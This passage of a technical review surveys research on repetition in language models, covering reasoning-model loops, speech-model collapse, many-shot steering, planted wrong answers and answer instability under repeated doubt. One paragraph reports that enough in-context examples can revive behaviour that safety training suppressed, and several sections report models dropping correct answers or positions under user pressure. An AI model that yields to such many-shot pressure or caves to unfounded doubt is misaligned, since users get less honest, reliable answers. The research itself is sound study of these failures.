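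Changes to the method made it less effective. When the loss allowed a token's probability to fall below the target without penalty, the model cut it to almost zero after a single copy and wrote worse text. When the training examples were only 150 tokens long, self-reinforcement disappeared in short contexts but gradually came back in longer ones.

### Loops in reasoning models

As models grew and their training data improved, looping became less severe. It returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures.

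A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. The threshold was set high because mathematical reasoning often repeats text for legitimate reasons. Counting any 10-gram that appeared ten times would have raised the share of QwQ-32B's responses counted as looping from 4 to 49 per cent. The team inspected some of the extra cases and found nearly all of them harmless, such as an algebraic expression used several times.

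At temperature 0, every model looped on some problems.

| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

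The two remaining models, both versions of Phi-4-reasoning, looped in 43 and 45 per cent of responses. Most models looped more on hard problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest third of problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest third. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems, because it often found the answer and then kept writing that it would now present it.

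OpenThinker3 is a student model trained by distillation, that is, on text written by a teacher model. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute OpenThinker3's additional looping to errors in learning.

They also had student and teacher continue the same text. On one problem, the student, the smallest OpenThinker3, had restated the same fact many times before entering a loop it never left. The team cut off its reasoning where that loop began and had both models continue from there with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts, and the teacher, QwQ, looped in none. Though limited to one problem, the test shows that a repetitive context does not by itself force a model to loop.

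#### Two ways that errors in learning cause loops

One proposed mechanism is what Pipis and colleagues call risk aversion. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes a useful step 70 per cent of the time and goes back to the start 30 per cent of the time. Going back is easy to learn, because it is the same action in every problem. The useful step differs from problem to problem, and the student may be unable to tell it apart from similar steps. If $n$ steps look alike to the student, the training objective leads it to divide the 70 per cent equally among them. Each gets

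$$\frac{0.7}{n},$$

which is 14 per cent when $n=5$. Going back still has 30 per cent and is now the most probable action, so greedy decoding selects it every time.

The team reproduced this with a small transformer trained to find paths in a graph. Five branches led from a central node, and only one reached the goal. The model often moved back and forth between the start and the centre. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48 per cent of cases, while choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20 per cent.

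A different mechanism can produce loops even when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the paths in the training examples took one of five branches at random and went back to the start after a wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 20 per cent. The trained model gave some branches slightly more, and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding turned this preference into a loop, in which the model visited one branch almost 12 times on average.

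This was not just the model copying its earlier choices from the context, because its second most probable option was also the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected that option. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, which reached a contradiction, restarted the analysis and repeated the same mistake five more times.

#### What a higher temperature repairs

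Raising the temperature largely removed the loops in the real models, but whether it also repaired the reasoning depended on what caused the loops. In the task with the slight preferences, the errors were small enough for a little randomness to overcome. Accuracy rose from 44 per cent to about 99 per cent, and at temperature 1 the model's paths were as short as a perfect student's.

Raising the temperature helped less in the task with a hard step. The team used a version of this task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches. At temperature 1, the model found the goal in 72 per cent of cases and took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. It had stopped looping, but it still gave the correct step too little probability. The OpenThinker3 models likewise wrote longer responses than QwQ at high temperatures.

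Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models after a reader, Taehyun Kim, pointed out a bug in the graph experiments. The figures here are the corrected ones, and the main conclusions did not change.

#### A disagreement about size

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no clear relation between looping and model size. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen because they tend to cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, and counted number loops separately from statement loops. In the Qwen3 reasoning models, statement loops fell from 10.4 per cent of tasks at 8 billion parameters to 4.3 per cent at 32 billion, while number loops rose from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent, so the total barely changed. This explains much of the disagreement with Pipis and colleagues, because the loops they describe in detail are statement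 loops, the kind that becomes rarer in larger models.

Number loops occurred in every kind of model and persisted at temperature 1. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Before a statement loop began, the model had often been repeating the same ideas in different words. A detector that checks only for identical text would miss this stage.

### One word in a spoken conversation

Loops also form in speech. Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, so they produce tokens continuously. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played 40 recorded human conversations to five such models for up to an hour. Two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only the last four minutes in memory and can run indefinitely. Moshi fell into repetition in 65 per cent of runs and PersonaPlex in 90 per cent. One run got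 stuck on "you go back to your normal life".

The team measured repetition with a score called Seq-Rep-4:

$$\text{Seq-Rep-4}=1-\frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{total number of four-word sequences}}.$$

One 32-word PersonaPlex passage contained the phrase "You can just kind of get away" three times. Only 20 of the passage's 29 overlapping four-word sequences were distinct, which gives a repetition score of $1-20/29=0.31$. Kim and colleagues counted repetition as starting when two consecutive passages scored at least 0.30. Using the models' text output, they found repetition in 62 of the two models' 80 runs. When they transcribed the audio instead, they found it in all 80.

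In PersonaPlex, each loop grew out of a word the model was already using. The team identified the word that dominated each repetitive period and traced it back through the conversation. That word's share of the model's speech was already rising before the loop began. Some increase was inevitable because the team chose the word for being frequent later, but the rise was gradual, as expected if repetition reinforces itself.

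In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested directly whether repeating a word makes a model keep saying it. They went back to a point at least 30 seconds before a loop and forced the model to say "purple" up to 32 times, then let it speak freely for 20 seconds. The model had not used the word in the previous two minutes. Without the insertions, neither PersonaPlex nor Moshi said "purple". After 32 insertions, the word made up 28.4 per cent of PersonaPlex's words, and most of the effect appeared within the first four insertions. In Moshi the share stayed below 10 per cent. The word had nothing to do with the conversation, so the inserted copies must have caused the models to repeat it.

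Both models also produced gibberish and silences lasting minutes, but these failures have a different cause from the repetition. They began after the models' memory had discarded its first entry, which works as an attention sink. They started later when the memory was longer, whereas the start of repetition did not depend on the memory's length. Keeping the first entry prevented gibberish in every run. In Moshi, it also cut the share of runs with repetition from 65 to 10 per cent, so losing the entry seems to make repetition more likely too.

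### Repetition in the training data

Human writers hardly ever repeat a sentence immediately, so it is not obvious why a model learns to expect another copy. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, such repetition occurs about 0.02 per cent of the time. But writers do repeat names and phrases, and a model may overgeneralize from them.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by dividing each of five datasets into six parts, according to how often pairs of words recurred within each text, and training a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. They also repeated word pairs at a higher rate than their training text, often more than ten times as high. In the output of a model trained on the full Wikipedia dataset, 47 per cent of word pairs were repeats, compared with 3.6 per cent in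 human text.

Repetitive texts may differ from others in subject and style, so sorting alone cannot prove the cause. Li and colleagues therefore also trained on complete datasets but randomly prevented the model from attending to repeated phrases. On the Wikipedia data, this cut repeated pairs from 47 to 9.8 per cent. Blocking attention to random words instead cut them only to 38 per cent, so the benefit came mostly from blocking the repeats. However, perplexity on human text rose from 22 to 28, because human text contains useful repetition that the model had become worse at predicting.

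Li and colleagues argue that the methods from Welleck's and Xu's teams all work because they penalise repetition during training. Even if that is right, it does not show that repetition in the data causes every loop, and the graph experiments point to other causes.

A few loops in the training data can produce self-reinforcement, at least in a small model. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop, the model's behaviour at the start of a path hardly changed. But once the model had begun to loop, its probability of going back to the start climbed towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

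Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added its most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43 per cent of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5 per cent. Something other than training data and size must account for the difference, but Zúñiga could not identify it. The test provides little evidence about ordinary use, because the pattern disappeared in most models when the context was extended to 16 tokens.

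### Large and current models

Most of the detailed measurements come from small or old models, though Li and colleagues also tested larger ones from that period. In the OPT family, repetition dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but fell little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Training Llama 2 on instructions and answers reduced its repetition when the examples contained little repetition, but not when they came from Wikipedia text. The two sets of examples also differ in other ways, so the amount of repetition in them may not fully explain the result.

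Commercial models from 2025 loop much less often. On LoopBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7 per cent with reasoning on, and almost all of these were number loops. Neither looped on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model looped on 12.3 per cent of LoopBench tasks. LoopBench contains only tasks that provoke loops, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

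Loops still occur. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that they are most visible in long chats, in small models run on people's own computers, and in quantized models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. According to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long task in Chinese. An earlier check with three attempts had found no repetition. If the true rate is 20 per cent, three attempts will miss the problem about half the time.

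## Experiments in which repeated examples and mistakes steer the answer

Repeated content can also change a model's answers without causing a loop. If a prompt contains fifty questions, each followed by the answer "yes", the model becomes more likely to answer the next question with "yes". This is an example of many-shot steering, which shifts a model's behaviour by placing many similar examples or statements in its context. The size of the shift depends on how many examples there are and whether they are copies of each other.

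### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how quickly examples change a model's answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B examples that each contained a question about whether it would make a certain statement, followed by the answer a particular personality would give, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. Half the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model could not match the personality by repeating one word. As the number of examples rose to 128, the model's answers shifted towards the personality slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The team saw similar results in a task adapted from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), in which sentences from financial news were labelled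 "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but with the labels switched around.

One way to describe such a curve is a power law. If $p_n$ is the probability of the demonstrated answer after $n$ examples, then

$$-\log p_n = Cn^{-\alpha}+D,$$

where $C$, $\alpha$ and $D$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $D=0$, the left-hand side halves each time the number of examples quadruples. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent after one example would have 10 per cent after 4, 32 per cent after 16 and 56 per cent after 64. The formula fits many curves, but it does not explain why examples have this effect.

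The Bayesian account offers an explanation. It treats the examples as evidence about which pattern the text follows. Suppose there are two possible patterns: either the answer is always "yes", or the answers are truthful and half of them happen to be "yes". A "yes" has probability 1 under the first pattern and 0.5 under the second, so by Bayes' rule each new example doubles the odds of the first:

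$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples}=\text{odds at the start}\times 2^n.$$

If the odds of "always yes" start at 1 to 1,024, they develop as follows.

| Examples | Odds of "always yes" | Probability of "always yes" | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3% | 52% |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 12 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 90% |
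| 15 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 98% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the first five hardly change the answer, while going from eight examples to twelve raises the probability of "always yes" from 20 to 80 per cent. This is the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues observed.

Real models learn less from later examples than from earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with a power of $n$:

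$$\log(\text{odds})=b+\gamma n^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. The two patterns are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

$$n^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the "always yes" example, counting in doublings gives $b=-10$ and $\gamma=1$. With $\alpha=0$ the crossover comes at 10 examples, as in the table, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it comes at 100. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the team fitted four constants for each task, averaged over many prompts, and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

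Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula directly with power laws. Their formula gives the probability of the next example after $n$ examples:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho_m$ is the starting probability of pattern $m$, $P_m$ is the probability of an example under that pattern, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. With $K=1$ and the two patterns above, the formula reproduces the last column of the table.

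On small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian formula and its rivals fitted the complete curves about equally well. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to only the first 5 per cent of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest most accurately, with an average error of 4.9 per cent against 6.2 per cent for the simple power law. On seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. The team therefore does not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. It also found that enough examples can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

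### When the examples are copies

The doubling in the table depends on every question being new. Suppose the prompt instead contains one question and its answer, "yes", ten times. The first copy doubles the odds of "always yes", to 1 to 512. For an ideal learner, further copies don't change the odds, because someone who answers truthfully would also give the same answer each time, so every repeated "yes" has probability 1 under both patterns.

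Arora and colleagues' formula leaves this out. To keep the mathematics simple, it treats all examples as identical but counts each one as new evidence. This simplification is reasonable for the average effect of many different examples, but it would greatly overstate what an ideal learner could infer from exact copies.

However, copies are strong evidence that the text repeats itself. Identical paragraphs are rare in ordinary writing, so a learner that sees several in a row should expect another. On this account, copies should have little effect on the answer to a new question but a large effect when the same question is repeated. The second prediction fits the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured with repeated sentences.

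*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models respond to messages that offer evidence about an answer, gives some support to the first prediction. In most models, repeating a message exactly had much less effect than one would expect from the effect of a single message.

Discounting copies does not protect a model against repetition that is harder to recognise. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that three differently worded messages from three agents can carry far less independent information than their number suggests if they all rely on the same document or tool. According to earlier work cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), statements about where documents came from can also weaken the effect of documents that are not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or 4 to 11 per cent in the odds. The same paper cites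 a finding that identical evidence can improve weaker models and harm stronger ones, so the effect of a copy also depends on the model.

Examples with different content can still repeat each other in form. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) examined what models learn from the parts that all the examples share, such as the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. Masking a marker that appeared in every example removed nearly all of the probability gain the examples had produced. The shared parts can also mislead the model. When the researchers reordered the options so that D was correct in more and more examples, the model's own answers shifted towards D. Each of these examples added evidence for the pattern "the answer is D", even though the questions were all different.

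### The same wrong answer several times

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested what happens when a question is asked again after a wrong answer. "Pigeonholing" is their name for the way a context can confine a model to a narrow set of answers. They ran ten models on ten tasks in two main set-ups. In one, the user suggests an answer while asking the question. In the other, the conversation already contains the question and a wrong answer that appears to come from the model, sometimes several times over, and the user asks the question again without commenting on the answer.

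GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did much worse when the context contained a wrong answer. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39 per cent when the user suggested the wrong answer and 37 per cent when it appeared as the model's own. On programming problems, the drops were 45 and 36 per cent. Nam and colleagues' headline figures, 38 per cent for mathematics and 40 per cent for programming, are averages of the two set-ups. The programming figure may not apply to easier problems, because they tested each model on 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt.

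Researchers varied the number of repeated mistakes on three small open models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. One earlier mistake lowered performance by 10 to 42 per cent, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 per cent. Going from one mistake to five lowered performance by at least 14 points, with a drop at almost every increase in between.

A conversation with five mistakes is also longer than one with a single mistake, so length could account for part of the additional drop, but it cannot explain which wrong answers the models gave. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, the experimenters picked the planted mistake at random from the three wrong options. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of a model's wrong answers should match it, unless the model was already much more likely to choose some wrong options than others. The actual shares were far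 higher and rose with the number of copies.

| Model | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

The models also became more consistent. Nam and colleagues had each model answer 50 of the questions 50 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that chose option $i$. Entropy is 2 when a model chooses all four options equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. With ten copies of a wrong answer in the context, average entropy fell from 1.16 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.86 to 0 for Gemma 2 9B. Anyone checking Gemma's reliability by repeating a question would have received the same answer every time.

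The format probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the finding that most models discount exact repetitions. A message repeated as evidence adds no new information about the question. In Nam and colleagues' conversations, however, each turn shows the same question followed by the same answer, which is an example of what the model has to do next. Each copy strengthens the pattern "this question gets this answer" without adding evidence that the answer is correct.

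Being able to solve a problem did little to protect a model from the planted mistakes. Across the 50 questions, a model's accuracy without the mistakes correlated only weakly with its accuracy with them, and the correlation generally weakened as the number of mistakes increased.

#### Opinions

Planted answers also changed the positions that models took on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their employees. Without a planted answer, the three commercial models departed from their usual position in less than 5 per cent of responses. This rose to 18 per cent when the user supported the opposite view and 28 per cent when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier answer. The larger effect came from text attributed to the model, so deference to the user cannot fully explain the changes.

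#### Correct examples

A correct answer in the context can also make a model's output less varied. The team wrote a correct solution that used an unusual method for each of five programming problems. In one problem, the task was to determine whether swapping at most two letters turns a three-letter string into "abc". The planted solution listed all six possible strings with their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved this problem by counting the letters out of place. With the planted solution in its context, it reproduced the list exactly.

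When the planted solution appeared in five earlier turns, Claude gave the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems, for which it had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different programs. On another problem, the number of different programs rose from 8 to 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced at least 38 different programs for every problem. Many of these may have used the same method, because the team counted programs as different if their text differed at all, even by a renamed variable.

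The effect was larger for open-ended questions. Nam and colleagues picked one of a model's own answers at random, put copies of it in the context and sampled 50 new responses at temperature 1. On questions from PRISM, a collection of real users' conversations, Gemini's average number of different responses fell from 49 with no copies to 34 with two and 8 with five. Without copies, Gemini gave a different response every time it was asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. With five copies of one response, it repeated that response word for word in 44 of 50 attempts. GPT-4.1 was far less affected, with 48 different responses before and 46 after five copies.

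### Mistakes that differ from one another

In Nam and colleagues' experiments, a model can go wrong just by copying. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that earlier mistakes also reduce accuracy when there is no single wrong answer to copy. In this task, the model looks up each word's number and adds it to a total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is therefore

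$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a model got each step right with a constant probability of $p=0.99$, half of all runs would still be free of mistakes after about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still correct after 15 steps. A constant accuracy would have to be below about 95.5 per cent to produce that result, so the model's accuracy at each step must have fallen during the run. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this drop by measuring accuracy turn by turn.

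Both the longer context and the mistakes in it reduced accuracy. When the team planted the earlier answers, larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost none to length by turn 100. But larger models were still prone to self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes, and in these tests they were more sensitive to planted mistakes than smaller models were.

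Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at predicting how a text continues. After a long series of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. This also fits the Bayesian account, because the wrong totals are mostly different numbers. Each is a separate example of someone making mistakes, so an ideal learner would have no reason to discount them as copies.

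#### Why thinking helps

The Qwen3 models stopped showing the effect when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason rewards correct answers, which could weaken its tendency to continue whatever is in the context. It may also be because the models worked out each answer afresh. Their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, and they did not refer back to their previous answers in the reasoning that the team read.

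Models without this training still got worse as the share of mistakes rose, even when the team prompted them to work step by step. Asking models to check their earlier total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context windows, and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from the checks and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing them.

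#### Showing the model less of its history

In another test, the team kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, a method called a sliding window. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate, as expected if its earlier mistakes were causing new ones. But a smaller window also makes the context shorter, so this test alone cannot show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes. The method was possible here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent that had to remember an instruction from the start of its run would lose it.

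This kind of failure is harder to identify in real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for cases in which earlier mistakes led to further ones. They estimated that this happened in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). These estimates rest on the team's judgement of the annotations, and nobody reran the agents with the mistakes removed.

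### Asking again without new evidence

Users also repeat themselves when they doubt an answer. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a multiple-choice question and then sent the same follow-up ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong") nine times. The follow-ups contained no information about the problem. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5 per cent to a low of 19.1 per cent with "You are wrong", and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 41.0 to 29.1 per cent.

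The team modelled these changes as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An answer is either correct or incorrect. At each follow-up, a correct answer becomes incorrect with probability $p_{TF}$, and an incorrect one becomes correct with probability $p_{FT}$. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at turn $i$, then

$$a_{i+1}=(1-p_{TF})\,a_i+p_{FT}\,(1-a_i).$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{i+1}=a_i$, and solving for that value gives the long-run accuracy:

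$$a_\infty=\frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}.$$

Suppose that at each turn a model changes 20 per cent of its correct answers to incorrect ones and corrects 10 per cent of its incorrect answers. Its accuracy moves towards $0.1/(0.1+0.2)$, or 33 per cent, wherever it started. Each turn removes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to that level, so a model that starts at 41 per cent is at 38.7 per cent after one follow-up and very close to 33 per cent after nine.

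Averaged over the three follow-ups, the projected long-run accuracy on MathQA was 6.6 points below the accuracy of the first answer for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points below it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the projected losses are much larger than the observed ones. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's projected loss was 15.6 points, but the largest drop during the ten turns was 5. For "Think again", the chain's prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini.

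The chain assumes that the ninth "Think again" has the same effect as the first. Where it fits well, there is little sign that the follow-ups have a stronger effect with repetition, unlike in a repetition loop, where each copy raises the probability of the next. Accuracy can still keep falling because every follow-up gives the model another chance to abandon a correct answer.

A control experiment supports this interpretation. He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions nine times to Gemini 1.5 Flash without a follow-up, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 per cent. Most of the loss must therefore come from the doubt expressed in the follow-ups. In ordinary conversation, such doubt is weak evidence of a mistake, since people are more likely to say "You are wrong" to someone who is wrong.

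Accuracy can also rise. On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4.1-nano's score rose by roughly 2 points from about 10 per cent. He and colleagues point out that switching between options at random would also raise such a low score, because random guessing is right more than 10 per cent of the time. They did not calculate error bars or test for statistical significance, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

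More capable models were not always steadier. In a version of the experiment that also reworded the question at each turn, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4 to 50.0 per cent on MathQA when told "You are wrong", while GPT-4o fell only from 89.5 to 84.1 per cent on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. The two models answered different questions, so their drops are not directly comparable.

### Conversations that grow without duplicates

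Conversations can go wrong even without repeated content. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents. The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces, and in the main set-up each user message added a new piece. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the model received the full instruction at once. Models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the rewording that came with the splitting explains little of the loss.

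The team ran every conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile score, which is close to the best, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

Models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that attempt even after the user had provided the missing facts. This resembles self-conditioning, since the model's own earlier text contributes to later mistakes. A single early attempt can be enough, as performance dropped even in conversations with only two user messages.

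Reasoning did not help here, although it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. The performance of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of the other models. One difference is that every turn of the running sum states exactly what to add, so a model can compute the total without consulting its earlier answers. In these conversations, the model has to combine requirements from several turns, which are mixed in with its own assumptions. The reasoning models also wrote answers that were a third longer, leaving room for more assumptions.

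Repeating the user's statements restored part of the lost performance. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when each message contained only new information and 65.3 in the "snowball" version, where each message also restates everything the user has said so far. A single recap at the end raised the score to 76.6 with far fewer copies, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the full instruction at the start. A chat system could not easily use such a recap, because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last.

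A reminder can be even more effective when the earlier turns are unrelated to the question. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) placed up to 64,000 tokens of other material before a question from GPQA Diamond. In one version, the material was a series of questions and answers on subjects such as history and law, and the task description appeared only at the beginning. Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6 to 12.8 per cent. When the team repeated the task description just before the final question, accuracy was 43.8 per cent.

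Lost knowledge can't explain the lower figure, 12.8 per cent, because choosing at random among four options gives 25 per cent. Many of the model's answers probably did not count as a choice. The task description specified the form of the answer, and the model may have stopped using that form after thousands of tokens of other questions and answers. That would also explain why adding one more copy of the description recovered nearly all of the loss.

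## Theory of endlessly repeated input

Experiments can test only a finite number of copies, but several teams have worked out mathematically what happens inside a transformer as the number of copies grows without limit. Their theorems help explain how repeated text crowds out an instruction and why the effect of further copies eventually levels off.

### Dilution in one attention head

Suppose an attention head reads 200 instruction tokens and $n$ copies of some other token, and each instruction token's score is 2 higher than a copy's. One instruction token then counts as much as $e^2$, or about 7.4, copies, so the instruction's total share of the attention is

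$$\frac{200e^2}{200e^2+n}.$$

| Copies | Attention left for the instruction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every softmax head dilutes in this way if the context is long enough. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest score in a head. In a context of $n$ tokens, the weight $\alpha$ of any single token then satisfies

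$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le\alpha\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

The upper bound holds because the softmax divides by a sum of $n$ terms, and the largest term is at most $e^{\delta}$ times the smallest. A transformer has a finite vocabulary and performs only continuous operations, so $\delta$ stays bounded as the context grows. Every weight therefore approaches zero, whether the added text is repetitive or varied.

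How soon dilution matters depends on $\delta$. When Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of program code through two Gemma models, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 across those of the 7-billion-parameter model, so a gap of 2 between an instruction and filler is realistic. A token that scores 5.7 above all others loses half the attention once there are about 300 others. But $\delta$ varied widely between heads. At 14.8, the largest value in the smaller model, the same loss takes about 2.6 million tokens. At 32.7, the largest in the other model, it takes over 100 trillion, so dilution is no practical threat to a head like that.

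The calculation with 200 instruction tokens also leaves out most of the network. A model has many heads in each layer, and tokens near the instruction can pick up its content in one layer and pass it on in the next. Attention weight also doesn't equal influence, since an attention sink can take a large share of the weight while adding almost nothing to the head's output. Theorems about whole networks have to account for these effects.

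### One copy more or less

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, asked whether a transformer can distinguish $n$ copies of a token from $n+1$. This is hard because attention computes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are. Without a causal mask or positional information, a transformer cannot count tokens.

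The mask and the position encoding help the model distinguish repeated inputs of different lengths, but not indefinitely. Barbero and colleagues compared a sequence with a version that repeats its last token once more. They proved that the model's final representations of the two become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades to zero with distance. They call this representational collapse.

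Computers store numbers with limited precision, so representations that grow arbitrarily close become identical at some finite length. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In Gemma 7B, the representations of two prompts that differed by a single `1` became nearly indistinguishable at this precision once the run was about 50 digits long. With random digits, this happened at a longer length. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

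If two contexts have the same final representation, the model gives the same probabilities for the next token. So if further copies don't change the representation, a model using greedy decoding that adds another copy after $n$ copies will also add one after $n+1$, and so on until something else stops it. This may contribute to the copying failures in which models kept writing one word or letter up to the output limit.

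Barbero and colleagues saw related errors in Gemini 1.5. They gave it a long run of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Its answers also improved when the sequence alternated ones and zeros, or when the prompt included a hint to check carefully. When asked to count ones, the model often answered 100 regardless of the true number, as if it were estimating instead of counting.

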